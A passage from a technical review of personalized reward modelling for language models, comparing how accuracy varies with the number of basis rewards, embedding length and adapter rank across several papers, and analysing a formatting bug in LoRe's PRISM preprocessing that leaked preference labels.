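With labels from real annotators, accuracy stops rising at one or two basis rewards in the sweeps that test values that low. On Community Alignment, RBD was as accurate with one basis reward as with twenty. *One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a slight gain from a second basis reward and no noticeable gain from more. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) reports its best results with eight or twelve basis rewards, but it tested no value below four.

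Cai and colleagues call their method Meta Reward Modeling (MRM), and Lee and colleagues call theirs Variational Reward Factorization (VRF).

| Method and dataset | Users | Comparisons per user | Values of K | Held-out accuracy | Standard deviation | Single shared model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RBD, Community Alignment | 200 | median 225 | 1, 5, 8, 10, 20 | about 67.0% at every K | 0.4 points, 5 seeds | 64.0% |
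| LoRe, Community Alignment | 200 | median 225 | 1, 5, 8, 10, 20 | 63.6% at K = 1, about 60.8% from K = 5 | 0.5 points, 5 seeds | 64.0% |
| MRM, dataset not stated | not stated | not stated | 1, 2 and a wide range above | slight rise from K = 1 to K = 2, then stable | not stated | not stated |
| VRF, Reddit TL;DR | 20 seen, 20 unseen | 150 seen, 50 unseen | 4, 8, 12, 16, 20 | highest at K = 8 (62.9%), marginally lower beyond | 1.1 points, 5 seeds | 60.9% |
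| VRF, PRISM | 623 seen, 623 unseen | about 9 | 4, 8, 12, 16, 20 | highest at K = 12 (61.8%), marginally lower beyond | 0.3 points, 5 seeds | 60.1% |

In the first two rows, the shared model is the pretrained reward model, and the accuracies come from adding the reported differences to its accuracy of 64.0%. In the VRF rows, the shared model is a Bradley-Terry model trained on the same comparisons. Accuracies in different rows are not comparable, because the papers use different language models and build response pairs differently.

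### Community Alignment from one basis reward to twenty

This sweep is the most informative because it includes K = 1 and has plenty of data per person. Eldagla and colleagues used 60% of the conversation turns for training, so a typical annotator contributed about 135 training pairs. Each judgement produces three pairs, so these come from only about 45 separate judgements.

They tuned the learning rate and the two penalties at K = 8 and reused those settings at every other rank. A larger K does not by itself loosen or tighten these penalties. Tuning at K = 8 could have given that rank a small advantage, but none is visible.

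RBD stayed 3.0 points above the pretrained reward model at every rank. The sweep could still have missed a small effect of rank. With five seeds per rank and a standard deviation of 0.4 points, two ranks have to differ by about half a point before the difference is distinguishable from variation between seeds.

At K = 1, RBD split the simulated personas into two groups, but on Community Alignment it gave 98.7% of the 1,000 fitted users (200 annotators in each of five runs) the same ranking of responses. Only the other 13 had a negative total weight. RBD at K = 1 is therefore almost exactly a shared reward model on this dataset, and adding 19 more columns did not make it more accurate.

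The 3.0-point gain over the pretrained model comes from the shared direction, not from personalization. When Eldagla and colleagues removed the per-user deviations, accuracy changed by less than 0.1 points. Any model trained on these annotators' choices has an advantage over the pretrained model, which was not fitted to Community Alignment.

The method of fitting the shared direction affected accuracy far more than K did. In a separate analysis on a single split, the shared direction from ordinary logistic regression scored 64.9%, while RBD's scored 70.5%. Both are single directions in the same 4,096-dimensional space, so the 5.6-point difference must come from the fitting procedure, such as the penalties and the stopping rule. Fitting deviations alongside the shared direction may also have helped by absorbing some of the noise from individual annotators.

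The 70.5% is 3.5 points higher than RBD's average in the sweep. Eldagla and colleagues say it comes from a separate fit but do not explain the gap. The absolute accuracy on Community Alignment is therefore uncertain. The gap casts less doubt on the flat curve, because every rank in the sweep went through the same procedure.

On the same data, LoRe, unlike RBD, was less accurate with more basis rewards. With one basis reward, LoRe is by construction a shared reward model, and it scored 0.4 points below the pretrained model. From K = 5 upward, it scored about 3.2 points below, because the extra columns let it memorize the training pairs. Whether the number of basis rewards appears to matter therefore depends on the method, but neither method benefited from having more than one.

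### Meta Reward Modeling and the second basis reward

MRM also gives each user K weights over shared basis rewards. LoRe fits each new user's weights from scratch, while MRM learns starting weights that work well for everyone and then adjusts them slightly for each user. MRM does this with model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), which trains the model in two nested loops.

The inner loop starts from the common weights w₀ and takes one step that makes a user's choices more probable, using 10% of that user's training data. The outer loop tests the adjusted weights on the remaining 90%, then changes both w₀ and the basis rewards so that the same step would have worked better. After training, a new user gets w₀ plus one or a few steps based on their own comparisons. The weights for a user with little data therefore stay close to w₀, which is a sensible default.

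Cai and colleagues also give more weight to users whose choices the model predicts badly. With their settings, a user whose loss is 0.5 above the median user loss in the training batch gets a weight of 0.73, and one whose loss is 0.5 below it gets 0.27.

They report that increasing K from 1 to a small value such as 2 gave a "slight improvement", and that results were "largely stable" after that. They use K = 2 in all their other experiments because it takes the least computation. They don't give accuracies for the sweep or list the values of K they tried, but their other results put rough limits on the size of the improvement.

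| Model | PRISM, seen / unseen | TL;DR, 100 pairs per seen user | TL;DR, 150 pairs per seen user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared Bradley-Terry model | 64.3% / 64.2% | 67.8% / 67.8% | 68.1% / 68.2% |
| MRM, K = 2 | 64.8% / 64.9% | 68.7% / 69.0% | 69.0% / 69.5% |
| MRM, K = 2, newer embeddings | 65.3% / 65.2% | 69.6% / 69.6% | 69.7% / 69.8% |
| MRM without extra weight on hard users | 64.5% / 64.5% | | |
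| MRM without basis combination | 63.8% / 63.8% | | |
| MRM without meta-learning | 63.1% / 63.1% | | |

All figures are averages over 20 random splits of the users. The standard deviations are between 0.4 and 0.9 points on PRISM and between 0.8 and 1.1 on TL;DR.

The third row makes the method's benefit look larger than it is, because that row uses embeddings from a newer version of the Skywork reward model while most of the baselines use the older version. Before any training on these datasets, the newer model already scores 0.6 to 1.0 points higher on PRISM and nearly 2 points higher on TL;DR. With the older embeddings, MRM leads the shared model by 0.5 to 0.7 points on PRISM and 0.9 to 1.3 on TL;DR.

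Only part of that lead can come from having two basis rewards. Without the extra weight on hard users, MRM scores 64.5% on PRISM, 0.2 to 0.3 points above the shared model. If the contributions are additive, this small gain is the combined effect of everything else that distinguishes MRM from the baseline, including the second basis reward, the meta-learned start and any difference in network architecture.

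Accuracy drops from 64.8% to 63.8% when basis combination is removed from MRM, but this drop does not measure the gain from going from one basis reward to two. The variant without basis combination replaces the whole model with a single neural network and adapts all of that network's parameters to each user, while MRM with K = 1 would adapt only one number per user. The variant scores below the shared model, which has no per-user parameters, so the drop probably comes from adapting too many parameters to very little data. Cai and colleagues attribute it to losing the ability to capture diverse preferences, but their experiment does not separate the two explanations.

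The variant without meta-learning keeps both basis rewards but trains each user's weights independently. Its accuracy is 63.1%, more than a percentage point below the shared model's and about the same as the 63.0% that Cai and colleagues measured for LoRe. So a second basis reward lowered accuracy on PRISM when each user's weights were learned from scratch. If it helped at all, it was only when training kept users' weights close to a common starting point.

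MRM may keep users' weights very close to their starting values. Cai and colleagues train with the Adam optimizer, whose first step changes each parameter by roughly the learning rate, regardless of the gradient's size. Their inner loop on PRISM uses a learning rate of 0.001. If the starting weights are around 1, one step moves a user's weights by about 0.1%, which would change the ranking only of responses that are nearly tied. The effect could be larger if the basis rewards have very large outputs that mostly cancel out.

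There is some evidence that the personal weights have an effect. Cai and colleagues found that MRM's accuracy rose steadily as they gave it more examples for each unseen user. The shared part of the model was already fixed, so a model that treated everyone the same could not have improved in this way. The improvement shows that two weights can carry some information about a person, but not that three or more would carry more.

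### Peaks at 8 and 12 in Variational Reward Factorization

The sweep by Lee and colleagues seems to support a higher number. They tried K = 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20 on three datasets. On the two with human labels, accuracy peaked at K = 8 (Reddit TL;DR) and K = 12 (PRISM). The TL;DR labels are workers' choices. For PRISM, they paired the responses that participants rated highest and lowest in each interaction. Accuracy also peaked at K = 8 on PersonalLLM, where the users are simulated.

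VRF represents each user's preferences as a probability distribution rather than a single point. An encoder network turns each of the user's comparisons into a normal distribution in a 64-dimensional space, and VRF multiplies these into one distribution, which gets narrower as the number of comparisons grows. Each basis reward also has a distribution in this space, and a user gives more weight to the basis rewards whose distributions are closer to their own. The weights are nonnegative and sum to 1, so K = 1 would again give everyone the same reward.

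The sweep starts at K = 4, so it does not show how much of the benefit was already present at K = 1 or 2. Accuracy could have risen gradually up to K = 8, or jumped at K = 2 and hardly changed afterwards. Both would be consistent with a slight peak at K = 8 and what Lee and colleagues call "marginal declines" beyond it.

The position of the peak is also uncertain. On TL;DR, the standard deviation over five seeds is 1.1 points, so the average for one value of K has a standard error of about 0.5. If all five values of K were equally good and their errors were independent, the highest of the five averages would still exceed the true accuracy by about 0.6 points in expectation. On PRISM, where the seeds vary less, the same calculation gives about 0.2 points. Using the same splits at every K would reduce these figures, but a small difference on TL;DR is still weak evidence that K = 8 is better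 than 4 or 12.

Changing K in VRF also changes the training objective, because one term penalizes basis distributions that are too close together and sums this penalty over all pairs. There are 6 pairs at K = 4, 28 at K = 8 and 190 at K = 20, so the penalty can become much stronger relative to the rest of the objective as K grows. Lee and colleagues suggest that too many basis rewards may cause redundancy or make optimization harder. The penalty may also have contributed to the decline, since they do not report rescaling it.

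VRF beats the shared Bradley-Terry model on human labels, by 2.0 points on TL;DR with 150 comparisons per seen user and by 1.7 points on PRISM. But several basis rewards can help even without personalization, because VRF lowers its confidence in a comparison when they disagree a lot about the two responses.

Suppose a user puts equal weight on two basis rewards. One scores response A 3 points above response B, and the other scores B 1 point above A. The weighted average puts A ahead by 1 point, which in an ordinary Bradley-Terry model means a 73% chance of choosing A. The two differences, 3 and −1, have a variance of 4, so VRF divides the average by √(1 + 4π/8) ≈ 1.60, which lowers the chance to 65%. The model still predicts A, so the adjustment doesn't directly change accuracy. It does affect training, because very high variance shrinks the gradients and gives ambiguous comparisons less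 influence on the model.

This mechanism needs at least two basis rewards, since the variance is zero with only one, but it would work even if every user had identical weights. When Lee and colleagues replaced this loss with the ordinary one, accuracy on PRISM fell from 61.8% to 58.2%, below the shared model's 60.1%. Removing the penalty on similar basis distributions had the same effect. On TL;DR, either change left VRF's accuracy within 0.3 points of the shared model's.

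Twelve basis rewards did worse than one on PRISM under the ordinary loss, though the other settings were left at values chosen for the full method. Changing the loss changed accuracy by 3.6 points, while varying the number of basis rewards, K, changed it only marginally. Testing VRF with the same weights for all users would show how much of its lead comes from personalization, but the published ablations do not include this test.

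The results for new users suggest that much of VRF's lead comes from modeling what users have in common. Lee and colleagues gave each method between one and nine comparisons from each unseen PRISM user. VRF was always ahead, and its lead over PAL, the next best method, peaked at 1.9 points with a single comparison. One comparison gives very little information about a person, so the lead there probably comes more from a better starting guess than from finer distinctions between users.

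Lee and colleagues also assigned each PRISM user to the basis reward with the largest weight, and found users spread across all the basis rewards. They take this as a sign that the basis captures diverse preferences. But the separation penalty pushes apart the basis distributions, not the reward functions attached to them, so two users can have different dominant basis rewards that still rank most responses in the same order.

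### Numbers of basis rewards chosen by validation

Bose and colleagues chose LoRe's number of basis rewards by cross-validation for the human datasets, as they did for PersonalLLM. They reported neither the chosen values nor a curve of accuracy against the number of basis rewards. They selected PAL's number of prototypes in the same way. The candidates started at 2 in both cases, so cross-validation could not have shown that one basis reward was enough.

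Their comparison with a shared model is the closest substitute for a result at K = 1. On PRISM, a formatting fault in the data affects this comparison. On TL;DR, LoRe clearly beat the shared model in the original paper, but two later papers that ran LoRe on the same source of human choices found a much smaller lead. Each table cell gives the average accuracy over seen and unseen users, first for the shared model and then for LoRe.

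| Experiments by | 100 pairs per seen user | 150 pairs per seen user | LoRe's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bose and colleagues | 60.0% / 65.6% | 63.7% / 66.5% | 5.6 and 2.8 points |
| Cai and colleagues | 67.8% / 68.3% | 68.1% / 68.6% | 0.5 and 0.5 points |
| Lee and colleagues | 59.5% / 61.3% | 60.9% / 61.7% | 1.8 and 0.8 points |

Lee and colleagues trained a different and much smaller language model, so their accuracies are not directly comparable with the others. Cai and colleagues used the same filtering and the same numbers of users and pairs as the original LoRe paper, with embeddings from the same family of reward models. Their LoRe is 2 to 3 points more accurate than the original, but their shared model is 4 to 8 points more accurate, so much of LoRe's original lead came from a weak baseline.

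A shared linear model is easy to fit badly on this dataset. It has 4,096 parameters, but 20 workers with 100 pairs each provide only 2,000 comparisons, so it can fit the training data perfectly without learning anything general. Its accuracy then depends on the penalties, the learning rate and when training stops. When the number of pairs per worker rose from 100 to 150, the shared model gained 3.7 points in the experiments by Bose and colleagues and 0.3 points in those by Cai and colleagues. A gain of 3.7 points from 50% more data suggests that the baseline used by Bose and colleagues was far from its best.

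LoRe's remaining lead on TL;DR is roughly 0.5 to 2 points. This is compatible with a small benefit from using more than one basis reward when each worker supplies at least 100 comparisons, but the chosen K is unknown and the standard deviations in these experiments are 0.5 to 1.3 points.

PAL's published comparison of K = 1 and K = 2 on Reddit TL;DR does not show where accuracy stops rising for real annotators, because Chen and colleagues derived the labels from summary length. On the workers' own choices, Cai and colleagues found PAL about 2 points less accurate than the shared model, while Lee and colleagues found it 0.3 points more accurate. The workers evidently do not split into two groups over length, or over anything else that PAL could detect as easily.

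## Why do published PRISM accuracies for the same method disagree?

Bose et al. (2025) reported that LoRe was 71.0% accurate on PRISM for both seen and unseen users, but its accuracy on PRISM was between 59% and 63% in three later papers that reran it. Bose et al.'s shared Bradley-Terry model averaged 62.5%, so personalization seemed to add 8.5 points. In the reruns, LoRe was no better than a shared model.

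Eldagla and colleagues attribute the difference to a bug in LoRe's released preprocessing code, which put brackets and quotation marks around the responses users rejected. A model trained on such data can pick out the preferred response from the punctuation, without learning anything about preferences.

| Experiments by | Language model | Before training on PRISM | Shared model | LoRe | LoRe's lead over the shared model |
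|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bose and colleagues | Skywork, 8 billion parameters, frozen | 58.0% | 62.5% | 71.0% | 8.5 points |
| Cai and colleagues | Skywork, 8 billion parameters, frozen | 59.5% | 64.4% | 63.0% | −1.4 points |
| Lee and colleagues | Qwen3, 0.6 billion parameters, fine-tuned | 54.8% | 60.1% | 60.0% | −0.1 points |
| Eldagla and colleagues | Skywork, 8 billion parameters, frozen | 59.0% | 63.3% | about 59% | about −4 points |

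The shared model in the last row is RBD's shared direction on a single split. The first three rows average seen and unseen users.

Chance can't explain the 8-point gap between the first two rows. Both papers averaged accuracy over 20 random splits of the users, and LoRe's standard deviation was 0.8 points in each. They also used nearly the same people (1,286 and 1,287 participants).

The papers build their test sets differently. Eldagla and colleagues, for example, kept PRISM's own split, with 15,754 held-out pairs from 1,029 users and a median of 15 pairs per user. But easier test pairs in the original paper can't alone explain the disagreement, because they should have raised the shared model's score too, and it scored 2 points lower there than in the rerun by Cai and colleagues.

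*PEBS* (2026) corrects a shared reward model's scores for each annotator. Its shared model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fine-tuned on 21,474 PRISM comparisons from 1,113 people, was 64.0% accurate on 5,402 comparisons from 278 other people. LoRe had only about 2,500 training comparisons, fewer than four per person. If 64% is near the limit for a shared model of this size, LoRe would have had to gain another 7 points from personal differences with that little data.

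The reruns also disagree with one another, but by less. Part of this disagreement comes from the size of the language model. A version of the *PEBS* model with half a billion parameters scored about 61%, roughly 3 points lower than the large one and close to the 60.1% that Lee and colleagues got from a model of similar size.

The fitting procedure also affects accuracy. On the same corrected embeddings, Eldagla and colleagues scored 57.6% with a shared direction from logistic regression, 59.1% with the average difference between preferred and rejected responses, and 63.3% with RBD's shared direction. Since the procedure alone can change a shared direction's accuracy by nearly 6 points, it isn't surprising that LoRe scores 59% in one rerun and 63% in another.

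### Brackets around the rejected response

In every pair, the released code stored the chosen response as a string and the rejected response as a list. The template that prepares text for the language model then printed the list in Python syntax, with brackets and quotation marks. If the user preferred "Try the coast in May" to "Try the mountains", the model received the first response as plain text and the second as ['Try the mountains'].

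A linear reward model sees each pair as the difference between two embeddings. With the fault, this difference has two parts:

e(x, chosen) − e(x, rejected) = p + f.

The vector p comes from what the responses say and varies from pair to pair, while f comes from the brackets and quotation marks and is roughly constant. A direction v predicts the choice correctly when v · p + v · f is positive. If v points along f, v · f is always positive, and the prediction is correct whenever v · f outweighs v · p, regardless of the prompt, the user or the reason for the choice.

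The same code formatted the training and held-out pairs, so a formatting cue raises accuracy on both. Testing on held-out pairs can therefore miss this problem, even though it reveals whether a model has memorized its training pairs. With the released code, Eldagla and colleagues got a held-out accuracy of about 98%. After they formatted both responses as plain strings, it fell to about 59%, level with the pretrained reward model.

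The 98% accuracy would not hold in use, because adding the brackets requires knowing which response the user rejected, and that isn't known when the model scores two new responses.

Eldagla and colleagues report that the formatting cue also made LoRe's basis rewards collapse, with every column converging on the cue's direction. LoRe's simplex weights help explain this. Because no weight is negative, turning any column towards that direction improves predictions for every user who gives the column some weight.

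Once the cue separates the responses in each pair, the model learns little more from the comparisons. In Bradley-Terry training, a comparison affects the parameters in proportion to 1 − σ(m), where m is the reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. This factor is 0.5 when m is 0 and 0.007 when m is 5, so a pair that the brackets already separate by 5 points has about 1/75 the influence of a pair whose responses receive equal rewards. Any real difference in taste between users therefore has little effect on the columns.

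Eldagla and colleagues also removed 151 of the 12,999 conversation turns (1.2%) because they had no rejected responses. For these turns, the original code had embedded an empty pair of brackets as if it were a response. If a model got all of these turns right and 59% of the rest, including them would raise its accuracy by about half a percentage point.

A simple check for this kind of fault is to choose at random which response counts as preferred before formatting the pair. Accuracy should then fall to 50%, but with the faulty code it would stay near 98%. Eldagla and colleagues randomized the labels of their corrected pairs and measured 50.6%. If they did this by reversing the finished embedding differences, though, the test would have given about 50% even with the brackets present, because each reversal also reverses the cue. The fall in accuracy from 98% to 59% is stronger evidence that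 the correction worked.

### The wrong reference vector

The second fault in the released code was that it used the wrong vector to represent the pretrained reward model. This vector should be the reward head, the final layer that turns an embedding into a score. LoRe's training can include a penalty that pulls the basis towards this vector.

According to Eldagla and colleagues, the code loaded the pretrained model without its reward head. It then took the last linear layer, which is inside the final transformer block, and used one column of that layer's matrix as the reward head. Because the column has the same length as the reward head, the mistake would not cause an error message, but it would replace the pretrained model's preferences with an arbitrary direction.

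This fault affects the accuracy reported for the pretrained model and the direction in which the penalty pulls the basis. It did not affect LoRe's training in the corrected comparison, because Eldagla and colleagues set the penalty's strength to zero, which matches the objective in the original paper. They still needed the correct reward head to measure the pretrained model's accuracy of 59.0%.

### What the brackets would do to a rank sweep

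A rank sweep on the faulty data would show the same high accuracy at every rank, even if users disagreed strongly. Ada and Ben, who disagree about length in the earlier example, needed two basis rewards. Suppose each response they rejected has brackets around it. In the third comparison, Ada chooses A and Ben chooses B, so the brackets are around B in Ada's data and around A in Ben's. A single basis reward that penalizes brackets gets all eight choices right, with the same weight for both users.

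Accuracy at K = 1 therefore rises from 75% to 100%, while accuracy at K = 2 stays at 100%. One dimension now appears to be enough in the sweep, although Ada's and Ben's preferences haven't changed.

Measuring effective rank would not reveal the mistake. If all columns point in the same direction, so do all the users' directions, and the effective rank is close to 1 at any K. The brackets would cause both the low rank and the flat curve, so the rank would not independently confirm the curve.

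Bose and colleagues chose K by cross-validation, which would fail on data with the cue for the same reason. All the candidate values would score almost the same on the validation pairs, so small random differences would determine the choice of K.

The other PRISM results don't appear to have this problem. Cai and colleagues don't state in their main text whose preprocessing code they used, but their best PRISM accuracy is 65.3%. Lee and colleagues, whose PRISM sweep peaked at K = 12, reached 61.8%. A cue in every pair should have made both accuracies far higher. The Community Alignment sweep by Eldagla and colleagues uses different data, and its accuracies of about 67% for RBD also show no sign of such a cue. Its flat curve is therefore separate evidence, even though the formatting fault would also have produced a flat curve.

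### Does the fault explain the published 71%?

The fault accounts for the 98% from the released code, but its link to the published 71.0% is less clear. Eldagla and colleagues attribute the difference in accuracy to the preprocessing, based on private correspondence with the LoRe team that readers can't check. They describe their own LoRe result as the closest replication they could obtain.

The other numbers in the original table don't fit a cue that is present in every pair. The shared model uses the same kind of embeddings as LoRe and needs only one direction to detect the brackets, so it should also have scored near 98%, but it scored 62.5%. PAL also shares most of its parameters between users, so a cue that works for everybody should have helped it with both seen and unseen users, yet Bose and colleagues reported 70.8% on seen users and 59.0% on unseen users. In the rerun by Cai and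 colleagues, PAL scored 61.7% on seen users and 61.4% on unseen users.

Brackets in only some of the pairs would not explain the published scores either. If LoRe gets 63% of ordinary pairs right, as in that rerun, brackets in about 22% of the pairs would be enough to raise its accuracy to 71%, but the shared model could have used them too. The baselines' data may have been preprocessed differently from LoRe's, or the released code may differ from the version used for the published table. Bose and colleagues could settle this by running the original code with and without the brackets and publishing all the scores.

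Whatever the cause, 71.0% is not a reliable estimate of LoRe's accuracy on PRISM. Three groups failed to reproduce it, and two of them used the same family of frozen embeddings as the original paper. LoRe's 8.5-point lead over a shared model, which was the main evidence that several basis rewards improve predictions for PRISM's participants, also disappears in all the reruns.

The fault that Eldagla and colleagues describe concerns PRISM, and there is no direct evidence of it in LoRe's other datasets. On Reddit TL;DR, Cai and colleagues got a higher accuracy for LoRe than the original paper did. If the fault had inflated the original result, correcting it should have lowered the accuracy.

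LoRe's lead on PersonalLLM has not held up as well. For the most diverse simulated users, where LoRe originally beat the shared model by 7 to 8 points, Lee and colleagues got 89.0% for LoRe and 90.4% for the shared model. They trained a different language model, so their result may only mean that a well-trained shared model leaves LoRe less room to improve accuracy. It isn't evidence of a fault in the original data.

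## Do longer user embeddings or higher adapter ranks raise accuracy?

There is little evidence that longer user embeddings or higher adapter ranks raise accuracy for real annotators. The clearest comparisons of several sizes either use simulated users or measure something other than pairwise accuracy. Results from a single size can't show where accuracy stops rising.

Embedding length and adapter rank are also harder to interpret than K, because a model may use only a small part of a long embedding, and even a rank-1 adapter can have thousands of user-specific parameters.

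### How a latent vector enters the reward

*Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan et al., 2024) introduced VPL. Its encoder summarizes each of a user's past comparisons and combines the summaries into a normal distribution, with a mean μ and a variance σ² for each dimension of the latent vector z. VPL draws z from this distribution, attaches it to the embedding of a new response, and feeds the result to a second network, the decoder.

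Training maximizes the log-probability of the user's choices minus β times a penalty. For each latent dimension, the penalty is

½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²).

It is zero only when μ = 0 and σ² = 1. If that holds for every user, the dimension contains no information about who the user is.

Poddar and colleagues tested VPL on simulated users who each judge responses by a single quality, such as helpfulness or honesty, as scored by GPT-4. With two types of user and GPT-2 as the language model, VPL's accuracy was 74.8% and a shared model's was 49.8%. With four types, the accuracies were 61.5% and 53.5%. The shared model did so badly partly because the researchers had removed the pairs on which all types agreed. A latent vector can therefore raise accuracy a lot when users disagree, but these results don't show whether a longer vector would help more.

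Bose and colleagues ran VPL with 512 latent dimensions and found that a new user's vector barely changed as they added more of that user's comparisons. This could mean that the vector settled after the first few comparisons or that it never depended on the user. The second explanation better fits their PersonalLLM results, where VPL only matched the common reward.

### Posterior collapse

Posterior collapse is a training failure in which the encoder gives every user nearly the same distribution over the user embedding z, and the reward stops depending on z. The model then works as a single reward model shared by all users, whether z has 8 dimensions or 512.

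Kim and Kim (2026) suggest two causes in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. First, text preferences are noisy and hard to compress, so z is unreliable while the encoder is still learning. Second, the decoder receives the full embedding of the response, so it can predict many choices without z.

Once the decoder's output no longer depends on z, the penalty can remove whatever information is left in z, even if β is tiny. Keeping that information doesn't improve the predictions, so even a small penalty pushes the encoder towards μ = 0 and σ² = 1. For example, a dimension with μ = 1 and σ² = 0.5 has a penalty of about 0.6 before multiplying by β. With β = 3 × 10⁻⁶, 512 such dimensions would add only about 0.001 to the training loss, compared with a loss of 0.69 for guessing at random.

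Kim and Kim measured collapse by counting active dimensions, which are those whose mean μ varies by more than a small threshold across the evaluation data. The table gives accuracy for the same kind of simulated users as in the original VPL experiments, with the share of active dimensions in brackets. SPL is Kim and Kim's modified version of VPL, and 3B and 8B are the sizes of the Llama language models in billions of parameters.

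| Method, model size and user types | β = 3 × 10⁻⁷ | β = 3 × 10⁻⁶ | β = 3 × 10⁻⁵ | Shared model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VPL, 3B, two types | 62.0% (0%) | 62.4% (88%) | 62.3% (14%) | 62.3% |
| VPL, 8B, two types | 62.5% (0%) | 62.7% (91%) | 62.5% (91%) | 62.6% |
| VPL, 3B, four types | 56.9% (0%) | 57.0% (0%) | 57.0% (0%) | 57.1% |
| VPL, 8B, four types | 57.3% (0%) | 57.1% (0%) | 57.2% (0%) | 57.4% |
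| SPL, 3B, four types | 61.5% (77%) | 61.6% (82%) | 61.6% (77%) | 57.1% |
| SPL, 8B, four types | 61.9% (94%) | 62.2% (96%) | 62.5% (86%) | 57.4% |

With four user types, VPL's z had no active dimensions at any setting, and VPL's accuracy matched the shared model's. Adding dimensions to z could only have helped if it also prevented this collapse.

The results for two types show that active dimensions aren't enough either. On the 3B model, the share of active dimensions rose from 0% to 88% between the two lowest values of β, but accuracy rose by only 0.3 points and stayed level with the shared model's. An active dimension shows only that the encoder's output varies. That variation may reflect which comparisons the encoder received rather than the user's type, or the decoder may not use it.

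With four types of user, SPL was 4.5 to 5 points more accurate than the shared model. For each user, it creates a fictitious opposite by swapping the chosen and rejected responses in every comparison, and it penalizes the encoder unless the two users' means have opposite signs. A collapsed encoder gives both users the same mean, so the penalty discourages collapse. SPL also uses a more flexible distribution for z and a different decoder, and the table doesn't separate the effects of the three changes. On the 8B model, SPL was most accurate when its share of active dimensions was lowest.

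VPL did much better in its original experiments than in Kim and Kim's, scoring 74.8% with two user types. Different test pairs probably explain much of the gap. A shared model scored 50% in the original experiment and 62% in Kim and Kim's, so Kim and Kim's test pairs must include some on which both types agree, or one type must be more common. Either would leave less accuracy for a latent vector to add.

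Swapping a user's choices is also a simple test for collapse. Pets is a small dataset in which two simulated types of user disagree about whether dogs or cats are better. On Pets, the swap reversed the sign of the mean in VPL's 3B model but did not change the 8B model's output. VPL scored 99.7% on Pets with the 3B model and 75.3% with the 8B model, so a larger language model can make the latent vector less useful.

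*Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026) uses the term "posterior collapse" for a different problem, a numerical failure in which the VPL encoder's output became NaN ("not a number") in runs on two simulated control tasks. Those runs don't show how many dimensions a working encoder uses.

Even a latent vector z that varies between users can have very little influence on the reward. *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences* (2026) describes a form of VPL in which a linear layer turns z into one adjustment for answer A and one for answer B. Only the difference between the two adjustments affects the prediction, so z has the same effect as a single number, however long it is. The adjustments also don't depend on what the answers say, so the formula as written can predict that a user favors whichever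 answer is labelled A, but it can't represent a preference for short or formal answers.

### Thirteen planted features and 32 learned ones

A model can also need more dimensions than the number of features that determine its users' preferences. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) simulated users who like or dislike each of 13 measurable features of a response, such as its length or number of adverbs. A user's score for a response adds the values of the features they like and subtracts the values of those they dislike. Thirteen basis rewards with signed weights are therefore enough to represent every user exactly.

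Their reward-feature model (RFM) replaces the final layer of a language model, Gemma 1.1 2B, with d outputs, and each user has a signed weight on each output. RFM is therefore a basis model with K = d, although each basis reward is a nonlinear function of the text. It has to learn its features from the simulated users' choices, without being given the 13 planted features.

The researchers varied the number of training users, the users' diversity, and d, then tested on 500 new users. Diversity depends on the probability p that a user likes any given feature. At p = 0.5, likes and dislikes cancel out on average, so users have no shared direction of preference. With 32 or more learned features, accuracy hardly fell as the users became more diverse, and 30 comparisons were enough to adapt to a new user.

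Thirty-two is well above the 13 that the design requires, probably because 13 outputs would suffice only if training made them span exactly the planted features. Additional outputs give training more chances to find each feature. The best number of dimensions for training can therefore exceed the number of preferences in the data. Barreto and colleagues also warn that with too many features, RFM can turn into a separate reward model for each training user, which doesn't help with new users.

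The same experiments included a model with many more parameters per user. It was an ordinary reward model whose whole final layer, 2,048 weights in a network of this size, was refitted for each new user. With ten comparisons per user, it was no more accurate than a model without adaptation, while RFM with 32 features scored around 70%. RFM did better because it had learned its features from data that recorded who made each choice, so they represented qualities on which users disagree.

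Barreto and colleagues also reproduced VPL's test with four simulated user types as closely as they could. RFM with 32 features scored 61.6%, about the same as VPL's published 61.5%.

### A longer embedding that did better

*PEARL* (2026) reports a clear advantage for a longer user embedding. The method learns from interactions with users while some of their preferences change. It is not a pairwise reward model, so its scores are not pairwise accuracies. Users averaged only about 3.3 interactions each. The table shows scores at three levels of preference change, each averaged over the middle half of results from 20 random seeds.

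| Numbers per user | Change 0.25 | Change 0.5 | Change 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.652 | 0.642 | 0.667 |
| 8 | 0.631 | 0.610 | 0.640 |
| 0 | 0.644 | 0.612 | 0.636 |

The 32-number embedding did best at every level, beating the 8-number one by 2 to 3 points. But the 8-number embedding did no better than having no embedding at two of the three levels, so accuracy does not rise steadily with length. *PEARL* suggests that the small embedding overfits while the large one has enough capacity to regularize well. This explanation is unusual, because 32 numbers are harder to estimate from three interactions than 8. A longer embedding also enlarges the network that takes it as input, which may affect training in ways unrelated to how many preferences users have.

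### User tokens and clusters

*LoRe* and RFM apply the user's weights at the end of the network, but a model can also take the user embedding as input along with the text. *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* (2024) trains a small user model together with the language model. The user model produces user tokens, which are vectors placed before the prompt as if they were extra words. The training method, P-DPO, derives the reward from the language model's own probabilities and has no separate reward model.

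Each token in a language model that is 4,096 units wide consists of 4,096 numbers, so the token count greatly understates how many numbers are specific to each user. A clustered version limits this number by building every user's tokens from a few shared ones. The number of clusters then resembles K, but the tokens pass through all the layers of the language model, so mixing two clusters doesn't simply mix their rewards.

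On the length-based TL;DR labels, P-DPO scored nearly the same with five clusters as with a separate vector for each user. These simulated users disagree only about length, so the result can't show how many clusters real annotators would need.

### Why adapter rank does not count ways of disagreeing

An adapter of rank 1 does two things to a layer with input h. It computes a single number, a · h, and then adds that multiple of a vector b to the layer's output. Suppose that everything above this layer is linear, so the reward is v · (output) for some fixed vector v. The adapter then changes the reward by

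(v · b)(a · h).

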